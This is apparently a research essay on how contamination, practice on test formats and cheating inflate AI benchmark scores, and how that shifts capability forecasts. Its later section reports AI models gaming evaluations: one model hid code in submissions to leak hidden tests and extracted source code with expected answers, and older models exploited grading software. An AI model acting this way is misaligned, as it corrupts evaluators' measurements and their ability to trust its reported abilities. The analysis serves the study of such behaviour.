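| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 | Under 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 | 20.7 (74.7 to 54.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 | Not given |

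Jain also had an AI system review 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix. That is about 55% of all the tasks, yet the score fell by only 14 points when the model lost access. If the other tasks were unaffected, Opus 4.8 could still solve roughly three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it had looked up. Hyrax's conclusion that buyers who relied on the score were paying for "lookup speed, not reasoning" is therefore too strong.

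The 14 points could overstate or understate the inflation. Blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer would normally consult, and the number of lookups depended on the wording of the instructions. However, the strict setup doesn't stop a model from using fixes it has memorized. Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, but its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, so the result is less likely to be self-serving.

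Many published scores already exclude this kind of help. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says its testers block network access and remove the later version history. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar precautions, although its testers block only GitHub's sites. A forecaster who subtracted Jain's gap from Epoch's scores would correct for lookups that the models couldn't make.

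### Why outsiders can't rely on contamination detectors

Writing a matched test is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to detect contamination from a model's behaviour alone. Most detectors rely on the assumption that a model is more confident about text it trained on. They compare its confidence on questions that may have leaked with its confidence on questions that can't have been in its training data.

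Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten methods for detecting contamination on models they had deliberately contaminated. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. This raised its average score by 8.8 points more than training on clean data did. At first, some detectors could tell the leaked questions from the others. After a short round of reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from rewards for its answers, every detector did worse, although much of the inflation remained.

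When the researchers instead contaminated a model that had already learned to reason, almost all the detectors did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident about the half of each benchmark it hadn't seen, so its confidence differed little between the two halves.

The experiment shows that a negative result from these detectors is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. It doesn't show that any major developer has hidden contamination. A model that reproduces a fix word for word was almost certainly trained on that fix, but researchers still have to measure how many points the exposure added.

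### Do these gaps apply to the leading models?

| Benchmark | Models | Method | Gap in points | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | Yi-6B-Chat, Phi-2, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Matched fresh test | 6.2 to 8.0 | 2024 |
| GSM8k | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | Matched fresh test | 0.2, −2.2 | 2024 |
| TruthfulQA (part) | 20 models, including GPT-4 | Retro-holdout | Up to 16; GPT-4 11.1 | 2024 |
| Six reasoning benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Deliberate contamination | 8.8 on average | 2025 |
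| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | Recall tests and review of 138 tasks | No net figure | February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude, GPT and Composer models | No web or version history | 0.3 to 9.1 | By July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Composer 2.5 | No web or version history | Under 1, 14.1, 20.7 | By July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Disguised code | 6.0 to 14.4 | September 2026 |

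The 8-point gap on GSM8k is a poor estimate of inflation for a leading model. It came from a small model that failed more than half the problems, and the best models of the same year had almost no gap. But that near-zero gap doesn't justify assuming zero inflation on harder tests. If Zhang and colleagues are right that strong models didn't need to remember the answers, memorization raises scores most on problems a model can't yet solve. Forecasters choose benchmarks that leading models still partly fail, so leaked answers would inflate scores more there than on school arithmetic.

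The 2026 coding results are more relevant, but they also need adjusting. Chen and colleagues mostly tested smaller, cheaper models, which may depend more on familiar code than the strongest models do. Jain tested a leading model of the time, but the gap he found applies only when testers let the model access the web or the version history. For a leading model without that access, an inflation of several points is plausible on an old public coding benchmark, and 14 points would be a high estimate. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 on fresh coding problems of matched difficulty, which would be the best way to narrow that range.

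## When does inflation change a forecast date?

To convert an inflation estimate in percentage points into a delay in months, forecasters also need to know how fast models are improving, how far they are from the threshold and whether the inflation is constant or growing. Time horizons are the simplest case, because forecasters plot them on a log scale, where every doubling covers the same distance.

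### A formula for the date

Suppose the measured horizon is D doublings short of the threshold and grows by g doublings a year. Without inflation, models reach the threshold in D/g years.

Now suppose today's measured horizon is i doublings too long, and this inflation grows by r doublings a year. The true distance to the threshold is then D + i. The true speed is g − r, because r of the doublings measured each year are inflation. The time to the threshold, in years, is

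T = (D + i)/(g − r)

The formula assumes that progress is steadily exponential and that r is smaller than g. If r equals g, the true horizon isn't growing, so it never reaches the threshold.

When inflation is constant, r is zero and the delay is i/g years, however far away the threshold is. Growing inflation also multiplies the whole wait by g/(g − r), so the delay is longer when the threshold is further away.

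METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. If the threshold is 167 hours and the horizon doubles three times a year, the threshold is log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings away. If the measured horizon is inflated by a factor of 10, reaching the threshold takes another 3.3 doublings, which moves the forecast date back by about 1.1 years.

| Inflation today | Growth of inflation | True distance in doublings | True doublings a year | Months to threshold |
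|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.8 | 3 | 15 |
| Factor of 10 | None | 7.1 | 3 | 28 |
| None | One doubling a year | 3.8 | 2 | 23 |
| Factor of 10 | One doubling a year | 7.1 | 2 | 43 |

The constant factor of 10 adds about 13 months to the forecast, and the growing inflation adds about 8. Together they add more than 27 months, rather than 21, because the growing inflation also slows the 3.3 extra doublings that the constant factor requires.

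Inflation that grows over time can delay the forecast date more than a constant inflation factor of 10 does if the threshold is far enough away. For a threshold eight doublings away, inflation that doubles every year would add 16 months, while the constant factor would still add 13.

The third row can apply even if there is inflation today, as there should be if inflation has been growing. When a forecaster's threshold is a measured horizon already known to correspond to useful work, today's inflation cancels out and only its later growth affects the forecast date.

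Uncertainty about r lengthens the average wait. Suppose a forecaster assumes there is no inflation today and thinks r is equally likely to be zero or two doublings a year. The wait is 15 months if r is zero and 46 months if r is two, for an average of 30 months. Using the average r of one would give 23 months.

### Why METR's trend can survive a tenfold error

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still predict that, within ten years, AI agents will complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. It estimates that such an error would shift the forecast date by about two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

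An appendix to the paper by Kwa and colleagues compares an error that scales every time horizon by the same factor with an error in the growth rate. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month of work. At 218 days per doubling, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add only 0.6 years to that forecast, while a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8.

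They have more confidence in the slope than in any one model's horizon because many of the errors affect all models alike. Tasks that take people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for AI. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, which would raise the trend line without changing its slope. A January 2026 note on the method's limitations, by one of the paper's main authors, likewise describes the slope and the date it implies as the most important estimates, rather than any model's exact horizon (METR, 2026).

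The two-year figure applies only to a constant error, and it was small compared with the nearly five-year wait at the time. In the worked example, the same error adds only 13 months but nearly doubles the wait. Constant inflation causes a shorter delay when the trend is faster, but that delay takes up a larger share of the time left as models approach the threshold.

Differences between kinds of task illustrate the two patterns, although they aren't examples of inflation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at a similar rate, so computer use was only about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, so its gap with software would keep widening. The computer-use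 estimate is very uncertain, and METR says it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

### How an error makes the slope too steep

An error changes the slope of the trend line when it affects old and new models differently. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where the time horizon doubled about every 70 days. For models from the same period, it doubled every 143 days on METR's own tasks.

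METR suspects that the human time estimates are inaccurate. SWE-bench Verified's annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. METR's contractors, who didn't know it, averaged 33 minutes on four tasks rated at under 15 minutes. On two tasks rated at one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the 120 minutes METR had assumed for that category. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the estimates were far too short for easy tasks and about right for harder ones.

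Weaker models mostly solved the easy tasks, so their horizons on SWE-bench Verified came out too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on that benchmark, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. The stronger o1 had 51 minutes, compared with 39 on METR's tasks. The slope was probably too steep, even though the newest model's horizon was roughly right. This explanation doesn't involve memorization, but inflation that affected newer models more would also steepen the slope.

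An error also matters more when the trend is shorter. Suppose the newest model's measured horizon is double its true value and the oldest model's is correct. Between GPT-2 and o3, the measured horizon grew by nearly 12 doublings, so the error would account for less than a tenth of them. In a one-year trend with three measured doublings, it would account for a third. Growing inflation therefore distorts a forecast more if the forecaster uses only recent models to capture a possible acceleration.

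The METR note raises a similar concern about errors in task lengths. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even errors that vary with length should have little effect on the long-run doubling time. But most of the longer tasks lack human completion times, so their lengths are estimated, and a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

A few tasks can matter a lot at the long end of the scale. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a model's horizon can rise further if the model gets the tasks of eight hours or more right through luck or overfitting (learning the particular tasks too closely).

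### Percentage scores

Most benchmarks report the percentage of items a model gets right. Suppose a model has memorized a share c of the items and always gets them right. On the rest, it succeeds at its true accuracy p, the rate it would achieve on fresh items. Its score is

S = c + (1 − c)p

The inflation, S − p, equals c(1 − p). If the model has memorized 20% of the items and its true accuracy is 40%, it scores 52%, so the inflation is 12 points. If its true accuracy rises to 60%, it scores 68% and the inflation falls to 8 points. A better model could have solved more of the memorized items anyway, so memorization adds less to its score.

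A fixed memorized share therefore makes the measured trend too shallow. To see when the trend is too steep, write p′ and c′ for the yearly changes in p and c. The measured slope is

S′ = (1 − c)p′ + c′(1 − p)

This exceeds the true slope, p′, only when c′(1 − p) is greater than c·p′. The first quantity is the gain from newly memorized items that the model would otherwise have failed. The second is the real improvement that doesn't show up in the score because the model already got the memorized items right.

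The table shows three possible changes over one year. All figures are percentages, and the gains are in percentage points.

| Memorized share | True accuracy | Measured score | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, then 20 | 40, then 60 | 52, then 68 | 20 | 16 |
| 20, then 25 | 40, then 60 | 52, then 70 | 20 | 18 |
| 10, then 30 | 40, then 50 | 46, then 65 | 10 | 19 |

In the second row, the model memorizes more of the test during the year, yet its score still rises more slowly than its true accuracy. Evidence of increasing contamination therefore does not by itself show that a trend in percentage scores is too steep. Esposito and Zhang correctly argue that contamination makes the apparent rate of progress diverge from the real one, but the apparent rate can be too low as well as too high.

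Inflation can shift the forecast date by weeks or by years. Suppose a forecaster extends each trend in a straight line to 90%. In the first row, the measured trend reaches 90% in 1.4 years and the true trend in 1.5, a difference of about six weeks. In the third row, the measured trend takes 1.3 years and the true trend takes four. Straight-line forecasts are unreliable near 100%, but the contrast between the rows doesn't depend on the exact curve.

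The model also assumes that memorized items are as hard as the others. Esposito and Zhang expect easy items to leak more often, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and distribute them less widely. If so, a capable AI would have solved many of the leaked items anyway, and the inflation would be less than c(1 − p). But Spiesberger and colleagues found that hard and easy CodeForces problems were about equally likely to have duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, so easy items may not leak more often in every benchmark.

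The formula has the same form as a standard correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. METR corrects for guessing when it estimates time horizons from multiple-choice benchmarks. With four options, every model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so guessing is easy to correct for. Memorization is harder to correct for because the memorized share is usually unknown and can differ between models.

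### Constant on which scale?

Whether inflation is constant depends on the scale used to measure it. One alternative to percentage points is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which Epoch's index uses to relate scores to capability. A one-point difference is larger in logits near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain.

Suppose inflation always adds 10 percentage points to a benchmark score. Raising a score from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 logits, but raising it from 85% to 95% adds 1.21, about three times as much.

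Where only an overall score is available, METR converts it to a time horizon by assuming that each doubling of task length lowers a model's log odds of success by about 0.6. On a benchmark whose tasks are all about the same length, 10 points of inflation would then multiply the estimated horizon by about 1.6 for a model whose true accuracy is 50%, and by about 4 for a model whose true accuracy is 85%. If successive models improved from 50% to 85%, a constant 10-point inflation in their scores would therefore exaggerate the growth in their time horizons.

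When the memorized share c is fixed at 20%, inflation falls from 1.25 logits at 10% true accuracy to 0.41 at 50% and 0.25 at 90%. It never falls below 0.22, so it is almost constant for strong models.

In real data, the gap between two tests can also look constant on one scale and changing on another. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa fitted a line predicting the MMLU-Pro score from the MMLU score, where a slope of 1 means the gap is constant. The slope was 0.98 in logits, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. This gap doesn't measure inflation, because the two exams have different content.

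The gap may not be constant on a log scale either. When Costa compared seven models' horizons on the two versions of METR's task suite, each doubling on the older version corresponded to an estimated 1.21 doublings on the newer one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Three doublings a year on the newer version would therefore correspond to about 2.5 on the older one. A forecaster has to estimate inflation on the same scale and version of the test as the trend.

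### Inflation cannot grow without limit

On a percentage scale, inflation can't exceed 1 − p, where p is the model's true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 70% can gain at most 30 points from memorization, which would bring its score to 100% and leave the benchmark no longer useful for forecasting. Researchers then replace it with a new benchmark that models have had less chance to memorize, so inflation may fall before it builds again. Over a long series of benchmarks, inflation could rise and fall repeatedly without steadily increasing.

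Time horizons have no fixed ceiling, but their inflation is unlikely to keep growing for long. In the last row of the worked example, the true horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, after 43 months. If inflation kept growing throughout, the measured horizon would be about 19,700 hours, or nearly ten years of full-time work. People would presumably notice if a model that passed tests at that level could handle only a month's work in practice.

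This doesn't rule out the 43-month forecast, which can be right even if inflation stops growing. Suppose inflation has doubled every year and stops growing today at a factor of 10. True progress continues at two doublings a year, so models still reach the threshold in 43 months. The measured trend would slow from three doublings a year to two, and forecasters might mistake that for a slowdown in AI progress. The forecast date depends on how fast inflation grew during the period used to fit the trend.

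That history also limits which values of i and r make sense together. If inflation began at zero and grew by one doubling a year, it would reach a factor of 10 in about 3.3 years. Anyone who assumes fast growth but little inflation today has to explain why the growth began only recently, or why the test understated the abilities of earlier models.

### Why scores alone can't reveal growing inflation

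If a measured horizon doubles three times a year, real progress could account for all three doublings, or for two of them, with inflation adding the third. Both explanations produce the same trend line, so adding more scores from the same test doesn't help tell them apart. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes a related distinction between a benchmark score and its credibility as a sign of general ability, since a higher score isn't necessarily more credible.

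Epoch's index has the same problem. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Progress may have sped up, and they point to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But the index would have risen just as fast if progress had continued at the old rate while inflation grew by 0.34 units a year.

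Comparing how models do on fresh and public tasks can help show whether inflation explains the acceleration. To explain all of it, inflation would have to grow by about half a unit in a year and a half, which would make time horizons more than six times too long by the researchers' conversion. The best models of late 2025 should then do far worse on fresh tasks than on public ones.

Comparing old and new models on one benchmark doesn't separate capability from contamination, because newer models are usually both more capable and more likely to have seen the test. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to separate the two effects using models' release dates. In one dataset, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no models old enough to rule out contamination. In a larger one, the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8k scores was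 positive or negative depending on how they averaged the items.

They had more success giving each model both the original questions and reworded versions. Memorization should help more with the original wording, while real skill should help with both. They tested this method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the reworded versions, after subtracting the same gap for an uncontaminated model. Models trained only on the legitimate training data showed almost no gap.

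The method missed models trained on reworded questions, because those models had memorized the versions meant to serve as a clean comparison. Newly written questions did detect them. To tell whether inflation is growing, researchers would need to repeat such a comparison for each generation of models and see whether the gap in scores widens.

Xiao and Cheng also found that rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models (rank correlation 0.997). That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but much less so for a forecaster. If three successive models have true accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60% but score 42%, 56% and 70%, the ranking is correct, but the measured gain is 28 points instead of 20.

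Even with a second test, a difference in slope is hard to detect with only a few models. Costa calculated that his comparisons of six or seven models had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 25%, so a smaller error could easily go unnoticed. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models that had taken both tests. If the measured slope in the worked example were 25% too steep, the wait would be 19 months instead of 15.

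## Has inflation grown from one model generation to the next?

Few researchers have compared older and newer models on the same benchmark and separated real improvement from better preparation for the test. The most detailed attempt covers open models trained up to mid-2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how test preparation can make improvement look faster than it is even if no questions leak.

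### Practice on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines "training on the test task", in which developers use knowledge about the tests to choose training data. For example, the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its data to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the mix of data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how each choice affected benchmark scores. The researchers consider this practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

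They took 56 base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and split them at November 2023. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. The researchers fitted one equation to the models' scores on MMLU and another of the same form to their scores on GSM8K:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the compute used in the main phase of training, and r is the score a model would get by guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches c, after which accuracy rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. The advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

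The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage on each test shrank to within half a point of zero. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already done plenty of similar training.

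Two checks support this reading. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave only the newer models the best of several fine-tuning settings for MMLU, the advantage stayed within half a point of zero. They also fine-tuned some older models on the practice data. These models led untouched copies of themselves by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had led the older ones, and giving both groups further practice removed the lead.

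Memorized questions probably don't explain the newer models' advantage on MMLU, because the advantage depended on the question format, and a model that had memorized the material should do better in either format. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four answers and the model picks one. In the continuation format, the prompt contains only the question, and testers record whichever answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points, on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

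| Benchmark | Format | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Worked answer | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | Multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Continuation | 0.8 | Not given |
| ARC Challenge | Continuation | 0.1 | Not given |
| HellaSwag | Continuation | 1.2 | Not given |

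Newer models scored higher wherever the gap exceeded 2 points, and none of the smaller gaps was statistically significant. So at equal compute, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't appear to have more knowledge.

### Was the newer models' advantage inflation?

A model that has practised multiple-choice questions will also do well on new ones, so its MMLU score isn't inflated as a measure of that skill. The score is misleading only if it is read as a measure of knowledge. GSM8K is a harder case, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems improves a model's mathematics as well as its familiarity with the format. Older models caught up with newer ones after this training, but the newer models' ability is still real.

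Part of the problem was that the older scores were too low, which alone would make the trend line too steep. Without practice, models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 10²² operations of training compute. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly 17 times less. Smaller models had evidently learned some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't apply it in the test's format.

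The study holds compute fixed, unlike a forecast based on release dates. Frontier models improve partly because developers use more compute to train them. The adjustment keeps that gain but removes most of the apparent gain from using compute more efficiently. On a chart of the best scores against compute, models trained after November 2023 added an area of 0.18 on MMLU and 0.42 on GSM8K before the adjustment, and 0.03 and 0.08 after it. The chart also doesn't show that Llama 3 8B, which roughly matched Llama 2 70B for similar training compute, is much cheaper to run.

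These results don't imply that inflation keeps growing. The adjustment works only if a model that has had enough practice gains little from more. If so, practice makes scores rise faster while it spreads through the industry, then stops adding to the trend. A forecaster who fitted a line to scores from 2023 and 2024 would have projected forward a gain that could happen only once per test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nevertheless expect developers to find more ways of training on the test task and to use them more widely. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt, who has since written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. He is criticizing how the field measures progress, and much of that progress could be real even if he is right.

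### Did later models keep beating the old trend?

If test preparation had kept increasing, later models should have scored higher than earlier ones at the same compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They grouped thousands of open models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. For each period and benchmark, they fitted a curve showing the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of compute. They then counted how many of the next period's models scored above that curve.

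On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and a set of graduate-level science questions, the share stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. This is some evidence against growing inflation, but the same result would be expected if most developers had already adopted the practices of late 2023, since the first period ran to June 2024. The curves describe only the strongest open models. Growing inflation and real progress at fixed compute would both have raised these models' scores, so there can't have been much of either.

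In mathematics, by contrast, later models kept exceeding the old curve on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. This could be due to better training methods, leaked problems, or more training on similar problems, and the curve doesn't show which.

### A test for inflation after a benchmark's release

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also looked for inflation directly, by comparing leading models' scores on two mathematics tests. One was the 2025 AIME contest and the other was MATH-500, which was already public before any of the models came out. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on the AIME problems. The researchers fitted

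logit(AIME score) = α + β logit(MATH-500 score) + γP

where P is 1 for models released after that date and 0 for the rest. If the later models had seen the AIME problems, they should score higher on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, which would make γ positive. With 90 models in the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups shared, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers found no clear evidence of inflation but couldn't rule out a modest amount.

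The test could miss inflation that affects both benchmarks. A model trained on many competition problems, or one that memorized MATH-500 as well as AIME, might score higher on both without changing the relationship between them. The test could also give a false positive if newer training methods help more with hard problems than with easier ones, since γ would then be positive without any leak. And because the test compares only two groups, it estimates a single jump after the contest and can't show whether inflation rises with each generation.

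### Reasons to expect growth

A public benchmark is new to the models that predate it, but later models can train on it. *Task Contamination (2023)* compared 12 models' performance on datasets released before and after their training data was collected. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite research finding that models often do better on datasets that were already public when the models were trained.

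Training sets have also grown. Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in February 2023, and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion in April 2024. A larger training set is more likely to contain a given test item or something close to it. But the effect on scores needn't grow in proportion, because each copy makes up a smaller share of the training data.

As developers train on more rephrased text, they may add more semantic duplicates, which standard filters miss. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that contamination can also come from datasets that are derived from a benchmark but don't copy its wording.

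Reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks gives models practice at work that closely resembles many benchmarks. It also rewards whatever passes the grader. If a model passes by exploiting a loophole, it learns to look for loopholes more often and may do so on a test. Stronger models may also be better at finding them.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro weakly suggest that inflation has grown. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI then found roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. If every broken task rejected correct fixes, a model that only wrote correct fixes could score at most about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks some other way. A model scoring 23.3% need not have passed any of them. But some broken tasks may have accepted correct fixes,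 or merely been ambiguous, so these scores don't measure inflation.

### Reasons to expect little growth

Developers can filter their data more carefully. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence (2026)* describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check covered exact copies, near-duplicates and overlap in meaning. It involved a manageable five million or so possible pairs, but the same check on hundreds of millions of training texts would take far more computation. Filtering also doesn't remove the legitimate practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied.

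Some testers keep their tasks private. When METR runs private tasks on open models, it uses only hosting companies that can run the models without retaining the data. This makes one generation's test less likely to become the next generation's training data, though developers can still train on similar tasks.

The GSM1k results also suggest that stronger models may depend less on memorization, so inflation on a given benchmark could shrink as models master it. But nobody has repeated the GSM1k comparison across several generations of leading models on a test that is still difficult for them.

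### How far can cheating move a time horizon?

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

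| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings (log₂(270/11.3)). At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by more than 18 months of progress. Even the choice between discarding the runs and counting them as failures shifts it by 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months.

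The standard rule already gives no credit for detected cheating, so this gap does not measure the inflation in METR's published trend. The rule can even make a horizon too short. Suppose a model attempts a task six times, solves it honestly twice, fails once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if testers discard those runs and 83% if cheating counts as success. Without the loophole, the model might have solved the task in none, some or all of the runs in which it cheated, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 33% to 83%.

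If newer models cheat more often, the standard rule could make the measured trend too shallow, while cheating that reviewers miss could make it too steep. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* observes that the standard rule put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had measured four months earlier. METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. That makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe, but it doesn't show by how much the 11.3-hour figure might be too low.

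### Is cheating becoming more common?

No one has published comparable cheating rates across model generations. METR says it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run on ReAct, one of the programs it uses to let models act as agents. But it didn't publish Sol's rate, and its time-horizon page doesn't give rates for other models. METR also cautions that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

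One earlier model, GPT-5.4, has horizons under both rules. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so its numbers may be unreliable. If they are right, counting exploits added about 1.2 doublings to GPT-5.4's horizon, compared with at least 4.6 for Sol.

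That increase doesn't mean Sol cheated four times as often, because METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours and Sol's upper figure is far beyond that. In that range, a few extra successes on the longest tasks can lengthen the estimate greatly. Two models from one developer are also too few to establish a trend.

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) recounts METR's 2025 finding that older models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also cheated by exploiting the grading software. On some tasks where the model could see the scoring function, the rate reached 100% of runs. According to Notes from the Circus, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. These findings show that cheating is widespread, but they come from different tasks and don't give a rate of change.

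To measure how inflation changes from one generation to the next, testers would need to run each generation on the same tasks with the same prompts, detect cheating with the same methods, and publish horizons twice, counting cheating as success and then as failure. Until someone does that, a forecaster who assumes that inflation grows by a particular number of doublings a year is relying on judgment rather than a measured rate.

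## Is progress slower on benchmarks that resist contamination?

Another way to look for growing inflation is to compare public benchmarks with contamination-resistant ones, whose items are private, newly written or continually replaced, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them. If growing inflation explains much of the rise in scores on public benchmarks, scores on resistant ones should rise more slowly.

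Suppose models' true time horizon on some kind of work grows by v doublings a year. Inflation adds a doublings a year on a public test and b doublings a year on a resistant one. The public test then rises faster by

(v + a) − (v + b) = a − b

Constant inflation doesn't affect either slope, so comparing the slopes can't reveal it. The difference between them equals a, the growth of inflation on the public test, only if b, the growth of inflation on the private test, is zero. Private items prevent a model from memorizing answers, but they don't prevent practice on similar tasks or shallow generalization, which can raise scores on both tests. If practice adds half a doubling a year to each slope, it cancels out of the difference.

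The calculation also assumes that true ability grows at the same rate on both tests. If the public test covers arithmetic and the private one covers visual puzzles, a difference in slope may mean only that models are improving faster at arithmetic.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both tests should cover the same models over the same period, and testers should run the models with the same software. METR warns that many leaderboards mix results from different agent programs, which can make two models' scores incomparable. This is hard to avoid even within one organization. Kwa and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview in a different program because those models struggled to use tools in the program used for most of the others.

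The tests also need a common scale and similar starting difficulty. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. In their work on scaling, Zhang and colleagues found that such a curve fits leading closed models' best scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, about as well as a more flexible one. On this kind of curve, an improvement of one logit takes a model from 50% to 73%, but only from 5% to 12.5% or from 95% to 98%. Progress on a private test that starts at 5% will therefore look slower in percentage points than progress on a public test that starts at 50%, even if neither test's scores are inflated.

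Renewed tests can also change in difficulty when their questions change. Harder questions can keep scores flat while models improve, and easier ones can raise scores without any improvement in the models. Testers can correct for this by running some older models on each new set, but a leaderboard that shows only each model's latest score doesn't include that correction.

### Private tests saturate too

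The broadest comparison of public and private tests is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which studied saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks. One of its hypotheses was that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones because models can memorize public questions.

They measured saturation by how closely the five best models cluster:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

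S = exp(−R²)

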